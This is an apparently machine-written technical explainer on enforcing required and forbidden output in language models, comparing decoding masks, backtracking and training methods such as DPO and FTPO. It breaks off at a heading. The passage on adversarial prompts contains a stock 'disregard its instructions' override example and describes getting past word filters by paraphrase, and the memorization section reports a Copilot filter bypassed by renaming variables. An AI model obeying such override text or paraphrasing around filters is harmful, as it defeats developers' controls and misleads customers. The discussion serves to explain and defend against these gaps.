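# Hard decoding constraints and learned constraints: how reliably each makes a language model include or leave out given content

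## Required and forbidden output, and two ways to enforce it

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers who build products on such models often need the output to contain certain words, leave others out, or follow a fixed format. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, call such a requirement a constraint and define it as a testable statement about the output. They call a testable statement about the input a condition.

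Developers have two ways to enforce a constraint. With a hard decoding constraint, software blocks every choice that would break the rule as the model generates text, without changing the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its predictions). A learned constraint is a rule that the model tends to obey because of its training. *IFHierBench* (2026), a benchmark for instructions nested inside one another, divides earlier research in a similar way, into methods that intervene during decoding and training that builds compliance into the model. *VerIF* (2025), which concerns training models to follow instructions, uses "hard constraint" differently, to mean any rule that simple code can check, however the developer enforces it.

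Suppose an insurer's assistant answers customers' questions about their claims. Each reply consists of a message for the customer and a record for the insurer's software. The message must include the disclaimer "This is not financial advice". The word "guaranteed" must not appear in either part, because a customer could read it as a promise to pay. The record must be in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values inside braces, as in `{"claim_id": "C-1042", "amount": 1800, "status": "pending"}`. If a brace or quotation mark is missing, the software cannot read the record. Gârbacea and Mei would class the disclaimer and forbidden-word rules as lexical constraints, which concern words and phrases, and the JSON rule as a format constraint.

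### How a model produces text

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities that add up to one. Decoding is the procedure that turns these next-token probabilities into a text. Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens or more, and a word like "guaranteed" may take several of them. For illustration, let the assistant have written "Your payout is", and let the vocabulary from here on hold five tokens, with these invented probabilities:

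| Next token | after "Your payout is" | after "Your payout is guaranteed" | after "Your payout is likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| guaranteed | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| likely | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| pending | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| now | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| (end of text) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it produces "guaranteed" and then stops. This continuation has probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20.

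Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so about 40 runs in 100 continue with "guaranteed" and about 6 in 100 with "now". Developers usually adjust the draw with a temperature, a number that the decoder divides the logits by before computing the probabilities. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that a temperature near zero reproduces greedy decoding, a temperature of one leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and higher values push all tokens toward equal probability. With the numbers above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of "guaranteed" to about 54 percent and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 31 percent, but no positive temperature lowers it to zero.

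Beam search keeps several partial texts instead of one. At each step it extends every partial text with every possible next token, scores the results by their total probability, and keeps the best few. With room for two, the search first keeps "guaranteed" (0.40) and "likely" (0.30). Extending both gives ten candidates. The best is "likely" followed by the end of the text, at 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, which beats the 0.20 from greedy decoding. Beam search avoids the forbidden word here only because of these particular probabilities. If the end of the text had had probability 0.80 after "guaranteed", that continuation would have scored 0.32 and won. None of these procedures represents the insurer's rules.

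### Removing the choices that break the rule

The insurer could use rejection sampling, generating complete replies and checking each one until one passes. Welleck and colleagues point out that this process is not guaranteed to finish. Masking checks tokens before the decoder chooses one. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general loop. At each step, a checking program receives the text so far and the vocabulary, and tests whether appending each token would respect the rule. The decoder sets the probability of every failing token to zero and samples from the rest.

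What remains no longer adds up to one, so the decoder also has to rescale it. Write *s* for the prompt and the text so far, *p* for the model's probabilities, and *A(s)* for the set of tokens that the rule allows next. The masked probability of a token *v* is

$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{p(v \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A(s)]}{\sum_{w \in A(s)} p(w \mid s)}$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the token is in the allowed set and zero if it is not. After "Your payout is", the rule against "guaranteed" removes 0.40. The four remaining tokens sum to 0.60, and dividing each of them by 0.60 gives "likely" 0.50, "pending" 0.33, "now" 0.10 and the end of the text 0.07. Greedy decoding now writes "likely". Sampling can produce any of the four, and "guaranteed" cannot occur at this step however many times the insurer runs the assistant. Software usually gets the same effect one stage earlier, by adding minus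 infinity to the logits of the disallowed tokens, as in the formal definition in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026). The exponential of minus infinity is zero.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) state in *Constrained Decoding* that the formula requires at least one allowed token to have positive probability; otherwise the divisor is zero and the decoder has nothing to choose. The model itself rarely causes this, since exponentials are always positive. It happens when the rule allows no next token, or when another decoding setting, such as keeping only the few most probable tokens, has already removed the allowed ones.

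The mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the tokens it leaves, so "likely" is still one and a half times as probable as "pending". Over a whole text, however, the mask does not generally preserve the model's relative preferences. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a separate formula for the exact conditional distribution, which is the model's own distribution restricted to complete valid texts.

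How much work the checking program has to do depends on the rule. If "guaranteed" is a single token, the program only has to look it up. The claim record is harder to check because it isn't valid JSON until the last brace. The program must instead test whether the text so far is an extendable prefix, a partial text that can still be completed to satisfy the rule. An opening brace passes this test, but two commas in a row between fields fail because nothing written afterwards can repair them.

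A mask can do less to enforce the disclaimer, because the only token that breaks the rule is one that ends the text before the disclaimer has appeared. The mask can block that token until then, but the model may still put the disclaimer in the wrong place, or keep writing other things and never produce it. Constrained beam search is designed for this kind of rule. It keeps several partial texts and tracks which required words each already contains.

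### Training the model to comply

Learned constraints change the model's probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example prompts paired with responses for it to imitate. The insurer would collect customers' questions and write replies that carry the disclaimer, avoid "guaranteed" and end in a correct record. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the objective is the same next-token prediction as in the model's original training, except that only the response tokens count. The loss (the quantity that training lowers) for each of those tokens is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If an example continues "Your payout is" with "likely", the loss at that step is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. Training that raised the probability to 0.90 would cut the loss to about 0.11, and the other four tokens would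 share the remaining 0.10. "Guaranteed" becomes rarer as a side effect, but its probability stays above zero, and the examples never show that a reply containing the word is a mistake.

Preference training adds that missing evidence through comparisons, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The insurer might pair two replies that differ only in "likely" and "guaranteed". In the recipe that Lambert treats as standard, developers first train a reward model, which gives every response a score. The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is then 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is the difference between their scores, so a lead of two points corresponds to 0.88. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from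 the starting model. A simpler variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. In both versions, the judgment covers the whole response. A rater who likes the warmer of two replies may well choose the one without the disclaimer, and training will then push the model toward leaving the disclaimer out.

Reinforcement learning with a checker replaces the reward model with a program. The model writes several responses to each prompt, the program scores them, training makes the passing responses more probable, and the cycle repeats. *VerIF* uses code to check the length, format and keyword rules, scoring a response 1 if it meets all of them and 0 if it does not. A program like this could check all three of the insurer's rules. But if the responses to a prompt all pass or all fail, there is no difference in score to train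 on, so a model that never writes the disclaimer would learn nothing about it from an all-or-nothing score. Partial credit can help. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) averages separate judgments on each requirement, so a response that meets two of three earns 2/3 instead of 0. However, training then also rewards responses that break a rule.

### Rules in the weights and rules in the prompt

Any of these kinds of training can teach a model either specific rules or the general ability to follow instructions. The insurer can train its own three rules into the weights, so that the assistant tends to follow them without a reminder. Or it can use a model that someone else has trained to follow instructions, and state the rules in a system prompt, which is text that the developer places ahead of the customer's message. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark that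 tests this general ability with precise instructions, where a program can verify whether the model followed them.

Training can also move a rule from the prompt into the model's weights. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this with a teacher model that receives the system prompt and a student model that does not. The student generates a response to the input alone, and at each position, training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. After training, the student should behave as if it had the prompt. Ye and colleagues applied the method to system prompts for answering medical questions and for classifying harmful text.

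The choice matters most when rules change. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that material in the prompt has to be included again with every query, whereas distilling it into the weights takes a separate round of optimization for each new context. If the insurer's lawyers decide that "certain" is as bad as "guaranteed", someone can edit a system prompt in a minute, but changing a rule in the weights takes another training run.

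In both cases the constraint is learned. A system prompt changes the input from which the model computes its probabilities, but it doesn't set any of them to zero. The chat formats that Lambert describes join the developer's system prompt and the customer's message into a single sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each begins. The model learns through training to follow those markers.

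### What to ask of each method

A mask guarantees that any text that reaches its proper end satisfies the rule the checker encodes, because every step leaves a prefix that can still be extended to a valid text. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers only the decoding procedure, not whether the text ever ends or whether its content is correct. A perfectly formed claim record can still contain the wrong amount. A learned constraint has no such guarantee, only a compliance rate, which is the share of test outputs that satisfy the rule. At a rate of 99.9 percent, an insurer that sends 10,000 replies a day should expect about ten violations daily, provided that its customers' messages resemble those in the test.

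A mask adds work at every token, training takes data and computing time before the model's first reply, and a long system prompt has to be processed in every exchange. Masking may also make the text worse by forcing the model into wording it would otherwise be unlikely to produce, and training may do so by teaching the model one habit at the expense of others. Masking isn't always available, because it requires control over the next-token probabilities, and many companies that sell the use of their models over the internet don't provide that. Their customers depend on whatever controls the provider has built in.

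Inputs may also differ from those used in training or testing, which researchers call distribution shift. Customers may write in a language missing from the training examples, or ask about a type of policy that the insurer launched last week. A mask that depends only on the rule and the model's output so far applies to such inputs unchanged, although the reply may still be poor. Only testing can show whether a learned habit carries over to them.

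Finally, some inputs are unfamiliar on purpose. An adversarial prompt is written to make the model break a rule. For example, a customer's message might tell the assistant to disregard its instructions and confirm that the payout is guaranteed. A mask sets the probability of the forbidden word to zero no matter how much such a message raises it. But the customer wanted a promise of payment, and the model can still give one without that word, for example by writing "we will certainly pay you".

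## Writing the rule so that a program can check it

The insurer wants the assistant to promise nothing. It bans the word "guaranteed" because a simple program can search for a string of characters but can't detect a promise. The ban lets through promises made in other words, and it blocks some harmless sentences, such as "Payment is not guaranteed", a warning that the lawyers would probably want in every reply.

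"Promise nothing" comes closest to what Gârbacea and Mei call semantic constraints, which cover topic, sentiment and toxicity. They also distinguish hard-constrained generation, where every text must pass a yes-or-no test, from soft-constrained generation, where the text only has to be close in meaning to the developer's request. A mask needs a yes-or-no test that gives an answer while the text is still unfinished.

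### Word lists, patterns, grammars and formulas

A word list is the simplest kind of rule, but it still requires decisions about what counts as a match. Suppose the lawyers add "certain". A program that matches those letters anywhere will catch "certainly" and "certainty", but also "uncertain" and "ascertain", which are useful in a claims department. A program that matches only whole words will allow those two, but it will also allow "certainly".

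Regular expressions describe patterns of characters. The insurer's claim numbers fit the expression `C-[0-9]{4}`, meaning a capital C, a hyphen and four digits. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, rely on a classical result that every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton. This is a set of states joined by arrows, with a character on each arrow. The program begins in the start state, follows the arrow for each character it reads, and accepts the text if it stops in a final state. The automaton for claim numbers has seven states:

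```
0 --C--> 1 --hyphen--> 2 --digit--> 3 --digit--> 4 --digit--> 5 --digit--> 6 (final)
```

After "C-10", the program is in state 4. Only digits lead out of that state, so a letter there breaks the rule. The state number holds everything needed to check the next character, so the program doesn't have to reread the text.

A ban also fits this form. To ban "guaranteed", the automaton uses states 0 to 9 to track how many letters of the word the text has just spelled. After "guarantee" it is in state 9. From there, an "s" sends it back to state 0, but there is no arrow for "d", which would complete the word. All ten states are final, since the text may stop at any of them.

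A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to an unlimited depth, because it would need a separate state for every depth. A context-free grammar can describe such texts, because its rules may refer to themselves. If each claim record could list related claims, and each of those were a full record too, the grammar might read:

```
record  → { "claim_id": id, "related": [ ] }
        | { "claim_id": id, "related": [ records ] }
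records → record | record , records
```

To check a text against this grammar, the program adds a stack to the automaton. It puts an item on the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket, so the top item shows which bracket has to close next. Koo and colleagues point out that JSON in general needs a grammar, but JSON that follows a particular schema (a fixed set of fields and their types) usually doesn't, because the schema limits the nesting. A regular expression is therefore enough for the insurer's three-field record. Such expressions are hard to write by hand, and Koo and colleagues built tools that generate them from the schema.

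Logical formulas combine several words or phrases in one rule. Welleck and colleagues give the example (food or foods) and (table or tables), which requires one word from each pair. The insurer could write:

```
("This is not financial advice" or "This isn't financial advice")
and (not "guaranteed")
and (not "payout" or "subject to review")
```

Each line is a clause, and the reply has to satisfy all three. If the reply mentions a payout, the last clause requires it to also contain "subject to review".

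### Why requiring a string is harder than forbidding one

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) describes a form of beam search that works with formulas of this kind. The search sorts clauses by whether they currently hold and whether that can still change. When a reply begins, the payout clause holds because "payout" hasn't appeared. If the model writes "Your payout is", the clause fails until the model adds "subject to review", after which it holds permanently. The ban on "guaranteed" holds until the word appears, and can no longer be satisfied after that.

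A mask can enforce a ban on a word at one identifiable step, by removing the token that would complete the word. A missing disclaimer becomes a violation only when the text ends, so the mask has to control the ending. Blocking the end-of-text token is not enough to do this.

Most systems also cut a text off at a maximum number of tokens, whatever the mask allows. If the limit is 200 and the disclaimer takes seven tokens, the mask must force the first of them no later than position 194, even in the middle of a sentence. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a constraint reliable if the text remains an extendable prefix at every step. Like most earlier work, it ignores the maximum length, so a reply with one token left and no disclaimer still counts as an extendable prefix.

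Zhang and colleagues show how a checker can fail when it ignores the space available. They study diffusion language models, which can fill in later positions of a text before earlier ones. In their example, the model is writing a `for` statement in the programming language C, and one empty position remains between the opening bracket and a proposed closing bracket. The statement needs two semicolons there, which normally take two tokens. An earlier method accepted the closing bracket anyway, because it allowed for any number of tokens between the brackets.

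### From characters to tokens

All of these rules concern characters, but a mask removes tokens. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gives each string one standard sequence. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) explains that many other sequences spell the same string. A ten-letter word like "guaranteed" can be cut into pieces in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and a real vocabulary contains all the pieces needed for some of them.

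Suppose the standard token sequence for "guaranteed" is "guarant" followed by "eed". A mask that blocks only this pair will miss the same word written as "guarantee" followed by "d". Blocking "guarant" everywhere would also remove "guarantor", and blocking "eed" everywhere could interfere with "proceed" and "exceed". *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the word game Taboo, where banning tokens that overlapped with forbidden stems caught inflected forms but sometimes suppressed harmless words.

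Koo and colleagues keep the rule in characters and work out where each token leads in the automaton. For every state and every token in the vocabulary, they follow the token's characters one at a time. If there is an arrow for each character, they add an arrow for the whole token from the starting state to the final one. In the claim-number automaton, "C-" leads to state 2. From there, the token "10" leads to state 4, "1042" leads to state 6, and "10-" gets no arrow. The model can divide the digits in any way, because "10" followed by "42" ends in the same state as "1" followed by "042".

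The same procedure enforces the ban by removing every token that begins with "d", but only when the text so far ends in "guarantee". It also removes, at every step, any token that contains the whole forbidden word.

Tokens that straddle two parts of a format need no special treatment either. Koo and colleagues mention the token `x="`, which covers a variable name, an equals sign and an opening quotation mark. Their method also works for grammars, if the author writes the grammar so that the program never has to choose between two readings of the same text. The method can't add tokens that the vocabulary lacks, so if a rule allows numbers written with the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F but the vocabulary covers only the digits, the model can't write the numbers that need letters.

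Another problem is that fixed text in a template can end in the middle of what the model would normally write as one token. In an example from Welleck and colleagues, the template ends with "An unnatural token" and the model is supposed to complete the last word as "tokenization". The template already contains the token "token", so the model has to add "i", "zat" and "ion", which is an unusual way to split the word. Token healing removes the template's last token and requires the model's next token to begin with the same characters. The model can then choose "tokenization" as a single token.

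### What a string leaves out

With the right token arrows, a mask enforces a string rule exactly, but it doesn't cover other strings with the same meaning. The insurer can add "guarantee", "guarantees" and perhaps a few misspellings to its list, but it can't list every way to promise money. Required words cause a related problem in translation, where the sentence may need a different form of the term than the one listed.

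Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, measured this gap for copied text. They built a mask to stop language models from reproducing passages of their training data. At each step, the mask removed any token that would complete a ten-token sequence found at least ten times in that data. To save space, they stored the list of these sequences in a Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses a listed item but occasionally flags an unlisted one.

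They tried the mask on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, prompting them with the openings of passages from the training data. The continuations became much less similar to the originals. Some were still close copies, because the mask had changed only about one token after every ten. The models misspelled words, changed punctuation or spacing, and wrote "&" for "and".

Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's commercial programming assistant, Copilot, which had a filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a well-known routine for computing inverse square roots. When the researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot completed the routine with French names.

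The researchers also used a looser test, which counted a continuation as copied if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many word sequences two texts share. Without the mask, this test found up to twice as many copies as an exact comparison. The researchers warn that it may still miss some copies and may flag text that a person wouldn't consider copied. The figures are for 2022 models, but the gap comes from the rule itself, because an altered copy doesn't match the list, whichever model writes it.

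In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter on the output and listed five other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, and in April 2023, after he threatened to sue, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. But the filter that Ars Technica found blocked his name, so it also blocked true statements that used the name, and it would have missed a false claim that called him only "the mayor". OpenAI didn't explain the names to Ars Technica, so the link between the filter and complaints like Hood's is partly the outlet's inference.

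The filter also blocked a name regardless of whom it referred to. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, it was unclear which David Mayer the block was meant for. Ars Technica observed that a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would still write "David Meyer". OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" and told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

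This filter ended the conversation, whereas a mask would have steered the text around the name. Either way, a rule that matches only the name would treat everyone who shares it as the same person. OpenAI's help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, describes the company's current case-by-case review of requests to remove personal data, which considers whether the information is accurate, whether the person has a public role and whether the public has an interest in the information.

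### Deciding where a rule belongs

A developer can settle most cases by working through these steps before writing any code for the mask:

1. Collect a few dozen replies that should pass and as many that should fail, including awkward ones such as "Payment is not guaranteed". If two people disagree about where a reply belongs, rewrite the rule.
2. Try to separate the two groups with a word list, regular expression, grammar or formula. If the pattern makes no mistakes, and a program can tell whether an unfinished text can still pass, use a mask. The format of the claim record belongs here.
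3. If the pattern blocks good replies, check whether the model could easily word them differently. "Payment is not guaranteed" can become "payment depends on our review", so the insurer can live with that loss. A customer called David Mayer has no other name to offer.
4. If bad replies get through, keep the pattern for the wordings it catches and give the rest to a learned judge, which is a model that reads a reply and decides whether it meets the rule. "Promise nothing" splits in this way. For a rule like "be polite", where a pattern catches almost nothing, leave the whole decision to the judge and measure how often it is wrong.
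5. Test all the string rules together, within the length limit. If the lawyers changed the disclaimer to "Payment is not guaranteed" and left the ban in place, no reply could satisfy both rules.

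## Keeping forbidden words out

A program can detect a forbidden word as soon as the word is complete, so the remaining choice is when to intervene. Decoding software can block the word's first token, block its last token, or replace the word after the model writes it. Training makes the word less likely before the model starts writing.

### Blocking single tokens

The simplest ban applies to one token at every position in the text. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a paper on phrases that language models overuse, tested a version that adds −100 to the token's logit. This multiplies the token's weight before rescaling by e^(−100), about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so in practice the decoder never picks it.

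Banning a word is harder when it takes more than one token. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the word by its first token removes "cat" from every position, so the model also can't write "cat" itself or any other word that starts with that token, such as "category" if it is split into "cat" and "egory".

The damage grows as the list gets longer. For their Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues listed in advance the tokens to ban for each game card. They included every token that matched the start of a forbidden word's stem or began with the whole stem. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", which contains the common words "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"). The program banned 2,171 tokens for that card, including common prepositions and the token "larghezza" ("width"), which begins with "la". The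 average was 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145.

### Tracking the whole string

The usual remedy is to block only the token that would complete the word. At each step, a program compares the end of the text with all but the last token of each banned sequence. If they match, it sets the logit of that last token to minus infinity. To ban "catatonic", for example, it blocks "atonic" directly after "cat" and nowhere else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, used this method to stop small models from repeating a software command that had just failed. Masking the first token would also have blocked most corrected commands, because they open in the same way as the failed one.

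Tokenizers often encode a word differently when a space precedes it, so Gumaan bans both token sequences. He describes the ban as exact, meaning the model can't produce the banned string, so any remaining repeat has to be a paraphrase. This holds for the listed token sequences. The character automaton from the previous section also catches other ways of dividing the word into tokens.

One automaton can check for every banned string on a list. Its state records the longest ending of the text that could begin a banned string. Suppose the list holds "catatonic" and "attack", and the text ends in "cat". If the next letter is "a", the automaton moves to the state for the first four letters of "catatonic". If the next letter is "t", that "cat" can no longer become "catatonic", but the text now ends in "att", so the automaton moves to the state for the first three letters of "attack". It makes one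 move per letter, however long the list is.

Blocking the last token also has a drawback, because by then the model has already written the start of the word. Suppose the insurer's model writes "guaranteed" as two tokens, "guarantee" and "d". After "Your payout is", it gives "guarantee" a probability of 0.40, and then gives "d" 0.98. The mask blocks only "d", so 40 replies in 100 still begin the word. Each must then continue with one of the options that shared the remaining 2 percent, such as a misspelling. A decoder that looked ahead would count only the valid continuations of "guarantee", which have a probability of 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008. Adding the 0.60 for replies that start differently gives a valid total of 0.608, so about 1 reply in 76 would begin with "guarantee".

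*AdapTrack* (2025) describes the same problem in program code. If the model has written `matrix_` and the checker rules out the most likely function name, the mask forces the model to complete another name with the same beginning. The next most likely function may start with different letters, and the decoder can reach it only by going back and replacing `matrix`.

### Going back after a violation

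Backtracking removes banned text after the model has written it. Paech and colleagues built a sampler that stores the token probabilities at every position and scans the text for banned patterns after each new token. When it finds one, it returns to the position where the pattern began, lowers the probability of the token that started it, and draws a new token.

The reduction follows a formula with an adjustable strength *s* between 0 and 1:

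$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

At *s* = 0 the probability doesn't change, and at *s* = 1 the sampler divides it by ten billion, which Paech and colleagues treat as a hard ban. Values in between give a soft ban, which can let a pattern through. Before the new draw, the sampler applies a filter called min-p, which discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. If all the alternatives fall below that threshold, the banned word is the only candidate left.

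Paech and colleagues work through a case with a ban strength *s* of 0.2 and a min-p fraction of 0.1. The user has asked for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list of banned words. The model writes "The art of Tapestry". It gave "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.0005. The soft ban lowers 0.99 to 0.0099. "Mural" has only about 5 percent of that, so the min-p filter discards it and the sampler writes "Tapestry" again. To avoid an endless loop, the sampler then ignores the violation at that position. At a strength of 0.23, "Mural" would just pass the filter, but the sampler would choose it only about 9 times in 100 and accept "Tapestry" otherwise.

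This suits a writing tool. At *s* = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 percent of the banned patterns from ordinary stories and still allowed them in stories whose prompts required them. The insurer needs "guaranteed" kept out even when a customer asks for it, a request like the one for an essay on tapestries. To ensure this, the insurer's software would have to set the token's probability to zero and drop the exception for repeated violations.

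Backtracking can also block patterns that span a sentence. Paech and colleagues wrote regular expressions for constructions like "It's not X, it's Y", which a small model, qwen3-4b, overused. Their sampler reduced the count to zero. A mask that blocked only the last token of such a pattern would leave the model stuck near the end of the sentence.

The repairs are slow. On one Nvidia H100, an AI processor, the sampler reduced the amount of text produced per second by 69 percent with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000, so with the longer list the same output takes 25 times as long. Each time the sampler returns to an earlier position, it discards the text generated after that point, and with a long list this can happen hundreds of times in one text. The version tested also generated text in chunks and checked each chunk only at the end. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case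 values and consider lists that long excessive for most uses. The slowdown would be much smaller for an insurer with one forbidden word.

### Training the word out

Supervised fine-tuning, as described earlier, never shows the model that a word is a mistake. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added that information to the loss. At each position, the trainer names a set *C* of unwanted tokens as well as the correct token *x*, and minimizes

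$$L = -\ln p(x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \ln\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

where *α* sets the weight of the second term. With "likely" as the correct token and "guaranteed" as the unwanted one, the first term is −ln 0.30, or 1.20, and the second is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Lowering "guaranteed" from 0.40 to 0.04 would cut the second term to 0.04.

Welleck and colleagues used the method against repetition, treating earlier words in the text as the unwanted tokens. In a second version, the model wrote its own continuations and the trainer penalized every token in a repeated phrase. A trainer could penalize the tokens of forbidden words in the same way. In a 2019 model trained on Wikipedia articles, the two kinds of training together cut the share of repeated four-word sequences under greedy decoding from 44 percent to 6 percent. Their headline reduction of 97 percent compares the old model under greedy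 decoding with the new one under beam search.

DPO, the variant of preference training that skips the reward model, works with pairs. Write *p* for the model in training, *p*₀ for the model at the start, *y*⁺ for the chosen response and *y*⁻ for the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

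When each response is a single token, the bracket is the amount by which the chosen token's logit has gained on the rejected token's since training began. With *β* = 0.1, a gain of 2 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.60, and a gain of 10 lowers it to 0.31. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two logits apart long after the chosen token has become the more likely one. The loss also stays the same if both logits fall by the same amount.

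Paech and colleagues designed final-token preference optimization (FTPO) to avoid these effects. Its training data come from the backtracking sampler. Each time the sampler backtracks, it saves the text up to that point, the token that began the banned pattern, and the alternatives that passed the filter. In their example, the text ends with "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

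The FTPO loss has three terms. Let *y*[*j*] be the logit of token *j*, *y*₀[*j*] its logit in the starting model, *r* the rejected token, *C* the set of chosen tokens, *T* the set made up of *r* and the tokens in *C*, and *N* the rest of the vocabulary.

The preference term pushes each chosen token ahead of the rejected one until it leads by a margin *m*:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \ln\bigl(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\bigr)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = y[c] - y[r]$$

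The weight *w_c* is (*m* − Δ_c)/*m*, limited to the range 0 to 1. The margin *m* is 2 by default. If "Nadia" trails "Elara" by 1, "Nadia" gets the full weight of 1. If "Nadia" leads by 1, its weight is 0.5. Once it leads by 2, its weight is 0 and the term stops pushing it.

The target term holds the chosen and rejected logits near their starting values, but allows each of them a free range *τ*:

$$L_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \max\bigl(|y[j] - y_0[j]| - \tau,\; 0\bigr)^2$$

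With *τ* = 0.5, a logit can move by 0.4 at no cost, while a move of 1.5 costs 1.

The non-target term penalizes any movement in the rest of the vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{j \in N} \bigl(y[j] - y_0[j]\bigr)^2$$

The trainer adds the three terms together, with the target term weighted at 0.05 and the non-target term at 0.4 in the published settings. Both of these terms compare logits rather than probabilities, because probabilities must add up to one. When "Elara" becomes less likely, the probabilities of other tokens rise, and a penalty on probability changes would penalize shifts in tokens unrelated to the ban.

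Paech and colleagues tested the safeguards by changing them one at a time. With the default settings, training removed 85 percent of the banned patterns and left the writing quality score unchanged at 68 out of 100. When they raised the margin to 16, which in effect switched the limit off, training removed 98 percent of the patterns, but the model broke down into repeating single words and the score fell to 20. Without the target term, training removed 95 percent of the patterns and the score fell to 40. With the target term eight times as strong, the score was 70, but training removed only 56 percent of the patterns.

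### How the methods compared in Antislop

For the main experiment, Paech and colleagues listed the words and phrases that Google's gemma-3-12b used far more often than human writers did. The name "Elara", for example, appeared about 85,000 times as often. They made lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns, applied each method, and collected 1,000 stories per condition, using prompts that were not in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the writing on spelling, coherence, repetition and similar points. Suppression is the percentage drop in the frequency of the banned patterns. The diversity score measures vocabulary variety, with the original model set at 100.

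| Training method | Patterns banned | Suppression | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The backtracking sampler suppressed every forbidden pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than the original model's. With 8,000 patterns, banning the first token of each one lowered the quality score to 28 and made the stories repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

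The gap between FTPO and DPO was wider in stories of about 30,000 tokens, scored by another model. The original model scored 51, the FTPO versions 47 to 52, and the DPO versions 27 to 37. With 1,000 patterns, FTPO removed 89 percent from Mistral-Small but only 66 percent from Llama-3.3-70B, where the researchers had to train only the output layer to keep the text from degrading.

DPO may do better in other setups, because Paech and colleagues trained it on the single-token pairs they had collected for FTPO, whereas developers normally train it on whole responses. Raising *β* to 1.0 almost eliminated the loss of quality but lowered suppression to 75 percent on a list of 1,000. Language models gave all the quality scores, based on fiction, and the researchers call for repeating the evaluation with human raters.

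A 92 percent cut is a good result for a cliché, but if the insurer's model wrote "guaranteed" in 40 of 100 replies, the same cut would still leave the word in about 3 of them.

### Earlier comparisons on translations and copyrighted text

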